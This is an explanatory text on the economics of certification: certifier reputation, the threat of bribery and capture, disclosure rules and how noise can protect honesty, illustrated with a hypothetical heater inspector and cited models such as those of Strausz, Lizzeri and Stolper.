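# Certifiers' reputations and the credibility of certification when the certified party's conduct is partly hidden

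## What a certificate tells a buyer, and why the certifier must be believed

A certifier is a third party that examines a product or firm and tells buyers something about it. The practice goes back at least to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat. In 1894 American fire insurers founded the bureau that grew into Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. John Moody issued the first bond ratings in 1909. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) recounts this history and explains why buyers want certification. A certifier may judge the product better than they can, and it can pool the experience of many customers, which helps most with things people seldom buy, such as heart surgery.

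Buyers who need a certifier are badly placed to check its work, and the seller often pays the certifier's fee. So a buyer who relies on a certificate must judge the certifier as well as the product, and the certifier's record is usually the main evidence.

The example in this section is a hypothetical factory that makes electric heaters. The factory is the certified party, meaning the seller, firm or manager whose quality or conduct the certificate is about. A safety inspector, the certifier, examines each new model and either issues a certificate or refuses. Buyers see the certificate and decide what to pay. In some schemes, a regulator can also license the inspector, check its work or publish what the regulator knows about it. An inspector who, like an auditor, has the task of detecting misconduct while it is happening is called a monitor.

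### Fixed quality and hidden conduct

Hidden quality is something about a product that the buyer cannot see and the factory can no longer change, such as whether the heaters already sold have a sound design. Hidden conduct is investment, care or manipulation that outsiders do not see directly, such as the factory's week-by-week decisions about how carefully its workers wire the heaters and how soon it replaces worn tools. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, draw the same distinction for a consulting firm, whose client may be unsure how able the consultants are, how hard they will work, or both. Either kind of ignorance can prevent a sale that would have benefited both sides.

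One good test can settle a question about a fixed design, but a test of a factory's wiring in January is evidence only of its condition that month, and the factory may have tidied up for the visit.

Outsiders usually see some of the certified party's conduct, but how much they can infer about the rest depends on what hides it. Outcomes may be noisy. A well-made heater can catch fire because its owner dried clothes on it, and a badly made one can run for years. Dranove and Jin give the example of a car owner trying to establish why the brakes wore out early. Outcomes may also come late, as when poor wiring fails years after the inspector was paid. Other outcomes stay hidden until somebody checks. If the factory stops fitting the thermal cut-out that it showed the inspector, no one may know until someone opens a heater, so a clean record is consistent both with a careful factory and with an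 inspector who never went back.

### A good name as a reward, and a good name as a belief

Any model of reputation has to compare profit now with profit later. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A profit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9. Late outcomes discipline people weakly because they are discounted, since at the same δ a loss of 10 six periods from now is equivalent to a loss of only 5.3 today.

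The other tool is equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own plan.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, uses both in a simple model that fits the factory without its inspector. Buyers will pay 1 for a heater that works and nothing for one that does not. Careful work costs the factory e, and a carelessly made heater never works. If the factory sells only once, it will be careless, since it has the money before anyone switches the heater on. Buyers foresee this and pay nothing. If it sells in every period, buyers can pay 1 as long as every past heater has worked and stop for good after the first failure. A careful factory then earns 1 − e each period, worth (1 − e)/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor, while a cheating factory earns 1 once. Care is more profitable when δ exceeds e. With e = 0.3 and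 δ = 0.9, a careful factory earns 7 and a cheating one earns 1. With the same e, a very impatient factory with δ = 0.2 would earn only 0.875 from careful work, so it cheats.

Suppose that one carefully made heater in ten breaks down anyway. A permanent boycott would eventually ruin every honest factory, so Cabral has buyers stay away for a limited time and then return. With the numbers above (e = 0.3, δ = 0.9), a boycott of one period is enough to keep the factory careful, but it lowers the value of an honest factory from 6.0 to about 5.5 because buyers sometimes punish it for bad luck.

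In this model, a good name is a reward that buyers withdraw if the factory cheats, and nobody learns what sort of factory it is. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, regard this as a serious gap because, however often the factory has worked hard, buyers have no more reason to expect hard work tomorrow than they had on the first day. Another weakness is that the model also has an equilibrium in which buyers never pay and the factory never takes care, so honesty can last but is not guaranteed to.

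The alternative is to treat reputation as a belief about the player's type. This approach goes back to two papers about a chain store that faces a series of would-be competitors. Fighting a newcomer with price cuts costs the store money, so it would rather share the market unless fighting would deter later entrants. In the last market there is no one left to deter, so the store shares, and the last entrant, knowing this, enters. A fight in the market before it would therefore deter no one, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

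Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, break the chain of reasoning by adding a small doubt. Entrants now think the store might be "strong", meaning that it profits from a fight. A weak store has a reason to imitate a strong one, because a single concession would reveal that it is weak. If an entrant gains one half when the store shares the market and loses one half when it fights, and entrants put the chance of a strong store at one in ten, then in a run of 100 markets the first 97 entrants stay out. The equilibrium requires every plan to remain worth carrying out at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats. It also requires beliefs to follow the rules of probability wherever those apply.

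Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach much the same result with a slightly different approach. They define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behavior. They find that a reputation is worth more, and that a player will give up more to acquire it, when the player has more occasions left to use it and when it discounts the future less.

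In the belief model, the inspector is one of two types. The honest type always refuses a heater it finds unsafe, while the strategic type refuses one only when doing so is in its interest. Reputation is the probability that buyers assign to the honest type, and a strategic inspector may behave well for years to keep that probability high. Mailath and Samuelson show how much a little uncertainty about type can matter, using the example of a firm that chooses between high and low effort. When buyers are certain of the firm's type, a patient firm's average payoff can be anywhere from 1 to 2. When they see even a tiny chance that the firm is a type that always chooses high effort, a sufficiently patient firm's average payoff is not close to 1 in any equilibrium.

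The two models can be combined, and Bar-Isaac and Tadelis treat the mixture of hidden types and hidden actions as the more realistic case. Anyone who has to interpret a certifier's record needs the belief model, because only in that model does the record carry information. Whether a strategic certifier behaves honestly still depends on how future profit compares with present temptation.

Both 1982 papers assume that the player knows its own type, but a newly trained inspector may not know how good they are at finding faults. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) studies this situation for a manager whose performance gradually reveals their ability, and whose wage in each period depends on what employers expect them to produce. The manager works hard to look able, a motive economists call career concerns. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so on average they don't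 overestimate the manager's ability, but they would underestimate it if the manager slacked.

The motive fades as the record grows. The standard version uses normal distributions. If the initial uncertainty about ability has the same variance as the luck in one period's result, employers give the first result a weight of 1/2 in their estimate when it arrives, the second 1/3, and the tenth 1/11. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

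### Working out what to believe

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to apply by counting cases. Suppose that the inspector is honest with probability 0.8 and that half of all heater models are good. An honest inspector never passes a bad one, and a dishonest inspector passes everything. In 1,000 cases there will be, on average:

| | Good model | Bad model |
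|---|---|---|
| Honest inspector | 400, all certified | 400, none certified |
| Dishonest inspector | 100, all certified | 100, all certified |

That makes 600 certificates, 500 of them for good models. A certified heater is therefore good with probability 500/600, or 0.83. Without the certificate the probability was 0.5, and if buyers knew the inspector was honest it would be 1, so doubt about the inspector lowers it by 0.17.

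In the same table, 400 of the 600 certificates come from honest inspectors, so seeing a certificate lowers a buyer's belief that the inspector is honest from 0.8 to 0.67. This happens because dishonest inspectors pass a larger share of what they inspect. In this example a refusal would prove that the inspector is honest, so a buyer who hears only about passes misses the best evidence of honesty.

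If honest inspectors mistakenly pass one bad model in ten, then for every 1,000 models inspected, they certify 40 bad ones and dishonest inspectors certify 100. So when a certified heater turns out to be bad, the probability that its inspector is honest falls from 0.8 to 40/140, or about 0.29. The next certificate from the same inspector raises the chance that a heater is good only from 0.5 to 0.57.

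How far the belief falls depends on where it started. The evidence is ten times as likely from a dishonest inspector, so it divides the odds on honesty by ten, from 4 to 1 down to 0.4 to 1. If buyers had put the probability of honesty at 0.99, it would drop only to 0.91. If they had started at 0.8, a second failure of the same kind would bring it down to 0.04. Cabral gives the general formula for any number of successes and failures, which multiplies the likelihoods in the same way. The formula assumes that the inspector's type stays the same and that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Either assumption could fail in a real inspectorate.

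So far we have assumed that buyers can tell when a heater is bad. Suppose instead that they see only breakdowns, which happen to one in ten good heaters and half of bad ones. Among the 1,000 cases, honest inspectors have 60 certified heaters that break down (40 good and 20 bad), and dishonest inspectors also have 60 (10 good and 50 bad). After a breakdown, the probability that the inspector is honest is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.29 after a proven defect. This noise protects dishonest inspectors at the expense of honest ones whose certified heaters break down by chance.

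### Good news and bad news

Information about quality or conduct often comes from occasional public events. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010), in *Reputation for Quality*, call such an event good news if it is more frequent when quality is high, and bad news if it is more frequent when quality is low. A successful drug trial is good news about a biotechnology firm. An exploding battery is bad news about a computer maker, as is a malpractice suit about a doctor. For a monitor, bad news is an event, such as a default or a restatement of accounts, that reveals a failure the monitor missed.

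This distinction determines what a buyer should infer from a lack of news. Suppose a serious fire traced to a certified heater occurs in 2% of years under an honest inspector and in 20% under a dishonest one. A fire lowers the buyer's belief that the inspector is honest from 0.8 to 0.29, as before, but a year without one raises it only to 0.83. Reputations therefore grow slowly and collapse quickly when the only possible news is bad. If the only possible news is good, a year without any lowers the inspector's reputation.

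A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on how the market learns about that quality. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) studies a firm whose quality depends on its past investment, so the benefits of today's care last for some time. The paper defines reputation as the market's belief about the firm's quality and focuses on Markov perfect equilibria, in which actions depend only on current reputation and the player's private type or quality. Firms with poor reputations have the most to gain from investing when a breakthrough would prove high quality, whereas firms with good reputations have the most to lose when a breakdown would prove low quality. In the breakdown case, a firm whose reputation has already fallen may give up investing. A factory known mainly through its accidents fits this case, so the worst performers in a safety scheme are likely to be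 the hardest to improve.

### The decisions in a certification scheme

Someone who designs a scheme, or has to decide whether to trust one, faces these questions, and the early ones constrain the later:

1. Does the certifier have enough to lose? If a single payment for an undeserved certificate (economists call its acceptance capture) is worth more than the future business at risk, the rest of the design will not help.
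2. What standard should the certificate stand for, and how much should it reveal? The second part is the choice of a disclosure rule, the announced mapping from what the certifier finds to what it publishes.
3. Does the certifier gain from being thought strict, or from being thought lenient? Buyers and the sellers who pay the fee may want opposite things.
4. How long should a certificate last, and when should the inspector come back?
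5. How does a monitor's reputation change the conduct that it watches, and what should a regulator publish about the monitor?
6. How much comfort should anyone take from a long record without findings, a finding being a violation that an inspection detects and records?

The answers then have to fit a particular market, whether they concern how auditors are appointed, paid and assessed, how credit ratings are read, or the badges and certificates that sellers display on online platforms.

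## Testing whether a certifier has enough to lose

In Cabral's model, buyers pay the heater factory 1 for careful work that costs it 0.3, and the factory takes care because it would lose that margin on later sales if it cheated. Competition could shrink the margin. At a price P, taking care is worth (P − 0.3)/(1 − δ) to the factory and cheating is worth P, so the factory takes care only if P is at least 0.3/δ. With δ = 0.9, that minimum is 0.333, or 11% above cost. If the price falls to cost, the factory has no future profit to lose by cheating.

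Klein and Leffler built a general theory of promise-keeping on this premium in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their theory, a firm keeps its word when price exceeds salvageable production costs by enough that cheating would lose the firm more in discounted future profit than it would gain. The market price will then generally be higher than under perfect competition. Shapiro argues in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that the premium can persist without attracting newcomers who would compete it away, because it also compensates sellers for what they invested in their reputations.

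The same reasoning applies to a certifier's fee, but besides skimping on its work, a certifier may also be able to sell a false certificate to someone willing to pay for it.

### One bribe against all future fees

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, compares that payment with the business it puts at risk. In each period of the model, a new seller arrives with one item. Its quality, defined as what an informed buyer would pay, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the seller knows the quality, so without a certifier every item sells for the average, 1/2.

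An honest certifier charges a fee p, spends c on an inspection and announces the true quality. Sellers with quality above 2p buy a certificate. The rest sell uncertified, and buyers pay them their average quality, p, so a seller with quality of exactly 2p gets p either way. The certifier therefore serves a fraction 1 − 2p of sellers and earns (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period on average. Its most profitable fee, the static monopoly price, is (1 + 2c)/4, or 0.25 when inspections cost nothing.

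The certifier may instead offer, before inspecting anything, to be captured: for a payment b, it will certify the item at the top quality, 1. A seller who refuses can still insist on an honest inspection at the ordinary fee. A captured certifier doesn't need to inspect, so it also saves the inspection cost c. Strausz mentions a German laboratory whose unreliable BSE tests on cattle came to light in 2002, after which the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 animals. The laboratory seems to have been trying mainly to cut costs.

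A bribe of b is worth λb to the certifier, where λ is at most 1 because hidden payments often take inefficient forms. When Sony Pictures invented newspaper reviews praising its own films, seller and certifier were the same company, so the bribe lost no value and λ was 1. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts, was allegedly rewarded with lucrative extra work, which Strausz treats as a case of λ below 1.

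Buyers discover the item's true quality when they use it, and after one false certificate they never trust the certifier again. A certifier that sells a false certificate therefore keeps the bribe but loses all its profit from the next period on.

To find the honesty condition, take a seller with quality below 2p, who would get p without a certificate and 1 with a false one. This seller will pay up to 1 − p. Such sellers would not have bought an honest certificate, so the certifier gives up no current fee by cheating for them. (Strausz shows that smaller bribes, which would also tempt better sellers, are less of a threat.) The certifier stays honest if

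λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the gain from one bribe and the right side is the value of all future honest business. With λ = 1 and c = 0, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Fee | Honest profit per period | Largest bribe | Lowest δ that keeps the certifier honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.90 | 0.918 |
| 0.25 (monopoly price) | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 0.293 | 0.121 | 0.707 | 0.854 |
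| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.60 | 0.882 |

Fees of 0.10 and 0.40 earn the certifier the same profit, but honesty is easier to sustain at the higher fee. When the fee is high, more sellers of decent goods go without a certificate, which raises the price of uncertified goods, so a poor seller gains less from bribing the certifier. Near the monopoly price, a small increase in the fee barely lowers the certifier's profit but reduces the bribe a poor seller would pay, which is why Strausz finds that honest certification may need a fee above that price.

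The result is surprising, but in this example it matters only if δ is between 0.854 and 0.857. Low fees do much more damage. The form of the bribe also matters more, because the threshold at the monopoly price drops from 0.857 to 0.75 if λ is 0.5.

Passing the test makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. Strausz points out that the same model also has equilibria in which the certifier colludes in every second period and buyers expect it to.

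### Why size helps, and when it stops helping

A certifier that cheats collects one bribe but loses every future client, so a certifier with more future clients can be honest at a lower fee. Strausz calls this an economy of scale, although the cost per inspection doesn't fall as the certifier does more of them. If δ is 0.9 in the example above, a single certifier can be honest at any fee from 0.13 to 0.42. If two certifiers split the market equally, each has half as much to lose, and no fee keeps them honest unless δ is at least 0.921.

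Certifiers competing on price undercut one another until the fee reaches the lowest level at which buyers still believe them. A certifier that charges less wins no business, because buyers infer that it will take bribes. At the lowest credible fee, a certifier stays honest only if it serves the whole market, so competition leads to a monopoly with a low price. Strausz notes that real certification markets tend to be highly concentrated, though this could have other causes, such as the cost of making a new mark known.

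The same logic explains why sellers use an outside certifier when they could vouch for themselves. Suppose ten factories take turns selling, so each sells once every ten periods. A factory with a worthless item gains 1 by calling it perfect and risks losing an average of 1/2 on each later sale. It stays truthful only if δ is at least 0.96, whereas a certifier that serves all ten factories needs a δ of only 0.854.

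This argument assumes that the certifier can cheat for only one client before buyers find out. If buyers take years to discover false certificates, a large certifier can sell many of them in the meantime, so its gain from cheating grows with its size.

Strausz uses the model to warn about regulation. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States so that clients could not disguise bribes as consulting contracts. But it also reduced the future profit of honest auditors, which may have left them with less to lose. Both effects enter the inequality, but we would need figures for the profit and the bribe to tell which is larger.

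### When a false certificate may never come to light

Strausz's buyers always find out. In the heater example they often would not, because nobody opens the heater to look for the missing cut-out. The test is easy to extend to this case; what follows is an original calculation and not one of Strausz's results. Let π be the certifier's honest profit per period, b the value of the bribe to it, and q the probability that a false certificate comes to light by the next period. If buyers then leave for good, honesty requires

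qδπ/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Suppose a certifier earns a profit of π = 1 per period and can take a bribe of b = 5. It stays honest only if δ is at least 0.83 when discovery is certain, or at least 0.95 when only one false certificate in four is discovered (q = 0.25). A certifier with δ = 0.9 would therefore be honest in the first case and corrupt in the second. Its honest business is worth 10, while cheating is worth 6 (the bribe plus one last period's profit) if discovery is certain and about 18.5 if q is 0.25, because it can then take a bribe every period until it is caught. A scheme would have to expose at least 56% of false certificates to keep this certifier honest.

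The formula assumes that exposure ends the certifier's business. Stolper (2011), in *The Credibility of Certifiers*, regards Andersen's total collapse after Enron as rare and observes that certifiers more often lose only some of their business. If half the clients would stay, q must be twice as high to have the same effect.

Delay also weakens the threat. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that reputations work imperfectly because they reward good quality only after a lag. For a certifier, a lag reduces the present value of the loss from exposure and allows more time to take bribes. In the earlier case of certain discovery with δ = 0.9, exposure after one period costs the certifier 9 and the bribe is worth 5. If exposure takes two periods, the loss falls only to 8.1, but the certifier can take two bribes, worth 9.5 together, so it now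 gains by being dishonest.

### How slowly a dishonest adviser loses credibility

When a certificate turns out to be wrong, buyers may not know whether the certifier lied or made a mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies this problem in financial advice. In the model, as *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) describes it, a journalist receives imperfect information about an asset each period and publishes a recommendation. One type of journalist always reports honestly. The strategic type can profit by giving the public the opposite impression from what the information suggests and trading against it. Since honest journalists are sometimes wrong too, a bad recommendation damages a reputation but does not destroy it. Benabou and Laroque conclude that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly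 "without ever being fully found out".

An invented example illustrates how quickly lying can damage an adviser's reputation. Suppose that an honest adviser's tips are right 80% of the time. A strategic adviser with the same information lies about one tip in four, so only 65% of its tips are right. Readers know these rates but not the adviser's type, and they start out 90% sure that the adviser is honest. If honest advisers never made mistakes, the first wrong tip would expose a liar. Here it lowers readers' confidence in the adviser's honesty only to 84%, and a correct tip afterwards raises it to 86%. A strategic adviser who keeps lying at this rate will typically publish about 36 tips, nine of them lies, before that confidence falls to 50%.

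Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a false reputation cannot last forever under noisy observation. In their model, a long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player is either strategic or committed to some behavior, such as honesty. The public sees only signals of the player's actions. Any signal could follow any action, but if the player kept repeating one action, the frequencies of the signals would reveal it over time. If a strategic player would not choose the committed behavior in a single period, then in every equilibrium the public eventually becomes almost certain that a strategic player is strategic.

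The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after a very long record the public still thinks the strategic player might be committed. The two types must then be producing the same signals, or the public would have told them apart, so the public expects honest behavior and trusts the player fully. But after such a long record, one more signal barely changes the public's beliefs, so a small lie does almost no harm to the player's reputation. The strategic player therefore lies, and enough small lies reveal that the player is not committed, which contradicts the assumption.

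This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 proof that even a slight chance of commitment raises the average payoff a sufficiently patient player can count on, because the two results concern different times. Discounting gives the early periods most of the weight in that average, while Cripps and colleagues show that in the distant future, behavior approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the player's type. The threat of losing business can still support some honesty in that game. In their example, if good behavior produces a good signal 90% of the time and bad behavior 30%, a patient player whose type is known can average anything from 1 to about 1.83, compared with nearly 2 for one whose reputation is fresh.

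The theorem shows where beliefs end up but puts no limit on how long they take to get there, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust a certifier now. It also assumes that the certifier's type never changes. If owners or senior inspectors are replaced from time to time, the public has new reasons for doubt and a reputation can keep its influence.

A certifier may even be most likely to mislead when its reputation is very good. Mathevet and colleagues model an adviser, such as a health agency, that wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. In the agency's best equilibrium, it always announces a high risk once its reputation is good enough, and the public still follows its advice. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet find that credit rating agencies in their model exploit a good reputation in a similar way. In the health agency model, however, the range of reputations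 at which this happens shrinks toward zero as the agency becomes more patient.

### Inflation that buyers expect

In Stolper's model, unlike the cases so far, failing the test is a matter of degree, because the expected penalty rises with the number of inflated certificates. The certifier issues them until one more would raise the expected penalty by as much as a seller would pay for it.

Suppose that 100 sellers have good items and many others have poor ones, that buyers value a good item at 1 more than a poor one, and that each inflated certificate costs the certifier 0.8 in expected penalties. If buyers trusted the certifier completely, a certificate would sell for 1 and the certifier would profit from inflating. Buyers realize this and offer less for certified goods. The market settles at 25 inflated certificates. Of the 125 certified items, 100 are good, so a certificate is worth 0.8,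 which equals the expected penalty for issuing another inflated one.

Inflation does not fool buyers on average in this equilibrium, and the certifier gains nothing from it. The certifier collects 125 fees of 0.8, or 100 in total, the same as it would have earned from 100 honest certificates at a fee of 1, but it also bears 20 in penalties. It has what Stolper calls a commitment problem, because it would be better off honest if buyers believed it was honest, but as soon as they did, it would start inflating again.

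A dishonest certifier may therefore support tougher penalties. If the cost of each inflated certificate rises from 0.8 to 0.9, inflation falls to about 11 certificates, the total penalty falls from 20 to 10, and profit rises from 80 to 90. Stolper finds the same when penalties grow with the square of the number of inflated certificates, but the opposite when they grow exponentially. This makes a certifier's opinion of a proposed fine weak evidence about its honesty.

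### Payment in the form of a job

Strausz assumes that the certifier and the seller can enforce their secret bargain, although no court would enforce it. If the seller pays first, the certifier can take the money and report honestly, and if the certifier lies first, the seller can refuse to pay. A seller that deals with many certifiers might want to be known for keeping such promises, but later certifiers cannot see whether it paid the earlier ones.

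De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that hiring solves this problem for the firm. When a lenient inspector leaves for a well-paid job at the firm, every later inspector can see it, and nobody needs to make an explicit agreement. The firm can also say in court that it hired the inspector for their expertise. In their model, promises of future jobs can support capture in equilibrium, but implicit promises of hidden bribes cannot unless inspectors can tell their successors at no cost whether the firm paid.

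The firm's patience makes its promise credible. In De Chiara and Schwarz's numerical illustration, production is unsafe half the time, the inspector could hide the evidence in a fifth of those cases at a personal cost of 0.5, and approval is worth 20 to the firm. If the firm's discount factor is 0.9, it can credibly offer a lenient inspector up to 2.8 more than the inspector's next-best job pays. A patient client is therefore more dangerous in this model, whereas a patient certifier is easier to trust in Strausz's. An inspection company with a great deal to lose may still employ inspectors who have little to lose.

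There is some evidence that certifiers favor firms that may later hire them. De Chiara and Schwarz cite Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Those patents received fewer citations, and the favoritism was weaker when a recession made hiring less likely. The evidence on credit rating analysts is mixed. Kempf found that the more accurate analysts at Moody's were more likely to move to the banks whose securities they rated, but also that banks tended to hire analysts who had been too optimistic about certain deals.

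A ban on such moves would prevent this kind of capture but waste the inspectors' knowledge. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, under which only inspectors who reported a problem may later join the industry. They warn that it works less well when the firm can affect its own safety. A heater factory that wanted to recruit experienced inspectors would then have a reason to let them find faults.

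### What an outsider can measure

Rough figures can show whether the test is close, even though nobody outside the certifier will know its discount factor or the size of the bribes on offer. Suppose the heater inspector issues 200 certificates a year at $5,000 each and spends $4,000 on each inspection. Its yearly profit is $200,000, and at δ = 0.9 its future business is worth $1.8 million. A certificate for an unsafe model is worth $300,000 to the factory, which an outsider could estimate from sales and the price gap between certified and uncertified heaters.

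If a quarter of false certificates are discovered within a year, the expected loss from issuing one is $450,000 and the inspector should refuse the bribe. If the faults take four years to show, the loss is $328,000, which is barely enough to deter even an inspector who would cheat only once in that time. If a rival then forces the fee down 10% to $4,500, the inspector's profit halves, the loss falls to $164,000, and the inspector no longer has enough to lose. The profit margin therefore deserves as much attention as the fee.

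A large client may not need to offer a bribe, because it can threaten to leave. Suppose a client provides a share s of the certifier's profit and will leave permanently unless it gets one false certificate. The value of that client's business, sπ/(1 − δ), then takes the place of the bribe, and the condition reduces to s ≤ qδ. With q = 0.25 and δ = 0.9, any client that provides more than 22.5% of profit can threaten the certifier successfully. Accounts usually show each client's share of income, which understates its share of profit when the client also buys extra services at a high margin.

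The probability of discovery is the hardest figure to obtain. The best way to estimate it is to have an independent party retest a random sample of certified products, since complaints and accidents reveal only the faults that caused trouble.

Some signs suggest that a certifier has too little to lose. If certified heaters sell for hardly more than uncertified ones, buyers may be allowing for inflated certificates, as they do in Stolper's model, although the small price difference could also mean that the uncertified heaters are good. If a certifier kept nearly all its clients after an earlier false certificate became public, it has little reason to fear that another will be exposed. A certifier that is about to close or leave the market, like the chain store in its last town, has no later business to protect.

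## Choosing the standard and how much a certificate reveals

A certifier with enough to lose still has to decide what its certificate will mean. It could publish a heater's exact test score, a letter grade or only a pass. The exact score would tell buyers the most if they believed it. But a certifier paid by sellers may earn more by revealing less, and sometimes buyers can believe the certifier only if it reveals less.

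### Why a monopolist may reveal only a pass

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that commits to a disclosure rule. In some markets, a monopoly certifier's best rule reveals only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and the certifier can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

In Strausz's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and inspections cost nothing. A certifier that announces exact quality earns at most 0.125 per seller. Suppose it instead gives every item the same certificate and charges 0.5. Buyers assume that an uncertified item is worthless. Certified items are worth 0.5 on average, so they sell for 0.5, and every seller is just willing to pay the fee. The certifier then earns 0.5 per seller, which is the entire value of the trade and four times the most it could earn by announcing exact quality.

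The maker of a perfect heater earns nothing here. It can't buy proof that its heater is perfect, and if it refuses the certificate, buyers will assume its heater is the worst. The minimum standard in Lizzeri's result would exclude any heaters so dangerous that they were worth less than nothing, because passing them would lower the price of every certificate.

Lizzeri also shows that competition can lead to full disclosure, and the example suggests why. Suppose a rival publishes exact quality for almost nothing. Items with a vague certificate sell for their average value, so the sellers of the best items always do better with the exact one. They switch, the average falls, and the sellers of the next best items switch too, until no one will pay for the vague certificate.

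The exact certificate then also sells for almost nothing. In Lizzeri's model certifiers cannot lie, but a real certifier that earns no profit does not meet the honesty condition. Competition can therefore improve disclosure only while fees stay high enough to keep certifiers honest.

The monopoly result also depends on two restrictive assumptions, which Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out in *Certification and Market Transparency*. Information in this model changes who gets the money but creates no new value, and the certifier must charge the same fee for every certificate. If the fee could depend on the result, the certifier could publish each seller's exact quality and charge slightly less than that quality, such as almost 0.8 for a certificate of quality 0.8. It would earn practically the same 0.5 per seller.

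### Revealing what sellers know, and finding out more

Information creates value when it helps buyers decide how much to buy. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) includes this effect in a model where sellers only partly know their own quality. A factory may think its new heater design is probably safe without having run the test that would establish whether it is. A certifier can reveal what the factory already knows, or test the heater and generate new information.

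In their main example, quality is either high or low, and sellers' own estimates of the chance that it is high are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Ideally a buyer would take two units of a high-quality good and one of a low-quality good. The averages per seller are:

| What the certifier offers | Value created by trade | Certifier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No certifier | 1/4 | 0 |
| An empty certificate at one price | 1/4 | 1/4 |
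| The same empty certificate at many prices | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A full test that every seller takes | 1/2 | 0 |

The empty certificate becomes informative when buyers can see what each seller paid for it. A seller who is 90% sure of high quality pays 0.81, and one who is 50% sure pays 0.25. Sellers gain nothing by exaggerating, because the higher price cancels the benefit of the buyer's greater confidence. They gain nothing by being truthful either, but a slightly altered menu gives them a reason to be. The full test earns the certifier nothing, because sellers who expect to fail will take it only if it is free.

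In this example, the certifier does no testing, and a third of the possible value is lost. Celik and Strausz prove more generally that a monopolist certifier can maximize its profit by revealing everything sellers know, but that it leaves at least some sellers less than fully tested. They conclude that regulators should focus on increasing testing.

Economists call a claim that nobody can check soft evidence, and a verifiable result hard evidence. Many certifiers rely heavily on soft evidence. *Mediation Markets* (Corrao, 2023) cites research by Duflo and colleagues on environmental audits in India, which often used only what the factories reported. In Corrao's model, a monopolist certifier with only such reports often reveals more than it would under the contract that sellers like best, and more than Lizzeri's monopolist with hard evidence. It has to give sellers a reason to report truthfully,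 so it offers different results at different prices and leaves sellers part of the gain. The model assumes that a good rating is worth more to a seller whose product really is good. If a bad factory would gain just as much from the rating, offering different results at different prices is weak protection against false reports.

### When the seller can improve quality

An empty certificate removes a factory's reason to make its heaters safer, because buyers pay the same for every certified heater. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that a certifier's information strengthens the incentive to provide quality, but that quality stays below the level sellers would choose if buyers were fully informed.

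The certifier's fee can explain the shortfall. Suppose a good heater is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, and a factory can make its heater good with probability e by spending e²/2. If buyers could see quality, the factory would choose e = 1. If a certifier instead reveals quality for a fee f, only good heaters are worth certifying. A good heater then brings the factory 1 − f after the fee, so it chooses e = 1 − f. The certifier earns an average of f(1 − f) per heater, which is greatest at f = 0.5. At that fee, only half the heaters are good and the certifier earns an average of 0.25 per heater.

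Albano and Lizzeri also find that the certifier can achieve its best result with many disclosure rules, from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure. Being able to choose among them becomes valuable once the certifier can take bribes.

### Noise as protection against bribery

Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that an impatient certifier may be credible only if it reveals less. As in Strausz's model, the certifier can offer to sell its best certificate before it inspects anything, and buyers who catch it cheating never return. Buyers catch it when they find a bad heater with a certificate reserved for good ones.

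This example uses the factory and the fee of 0.5 from the previous one. Under full disclosure, a bad heater sells for 0 without a certificate and for 1 with a false one, so its maker will pay a bribe of up to 1. Honest business is worth 0.25 per period to the certifier. The certifier stays honest if 0.25δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.8.

Now suppose the certifier issues gold and silver certificates. Bad heaters always get silver. A lottery gives good heaters gold with probability 2/3 and silver otherwise. If 60 of 120 heaters are good, 40 get gold and the other 20 get silver, along with the 60 bad ones. Gold heaters sell for 1, and silver ones sell for 0.25 because 20 of the 80 are good. The certifier charges every factory 0.25, and they all pay because buyers assume an uncertified heater is bad.

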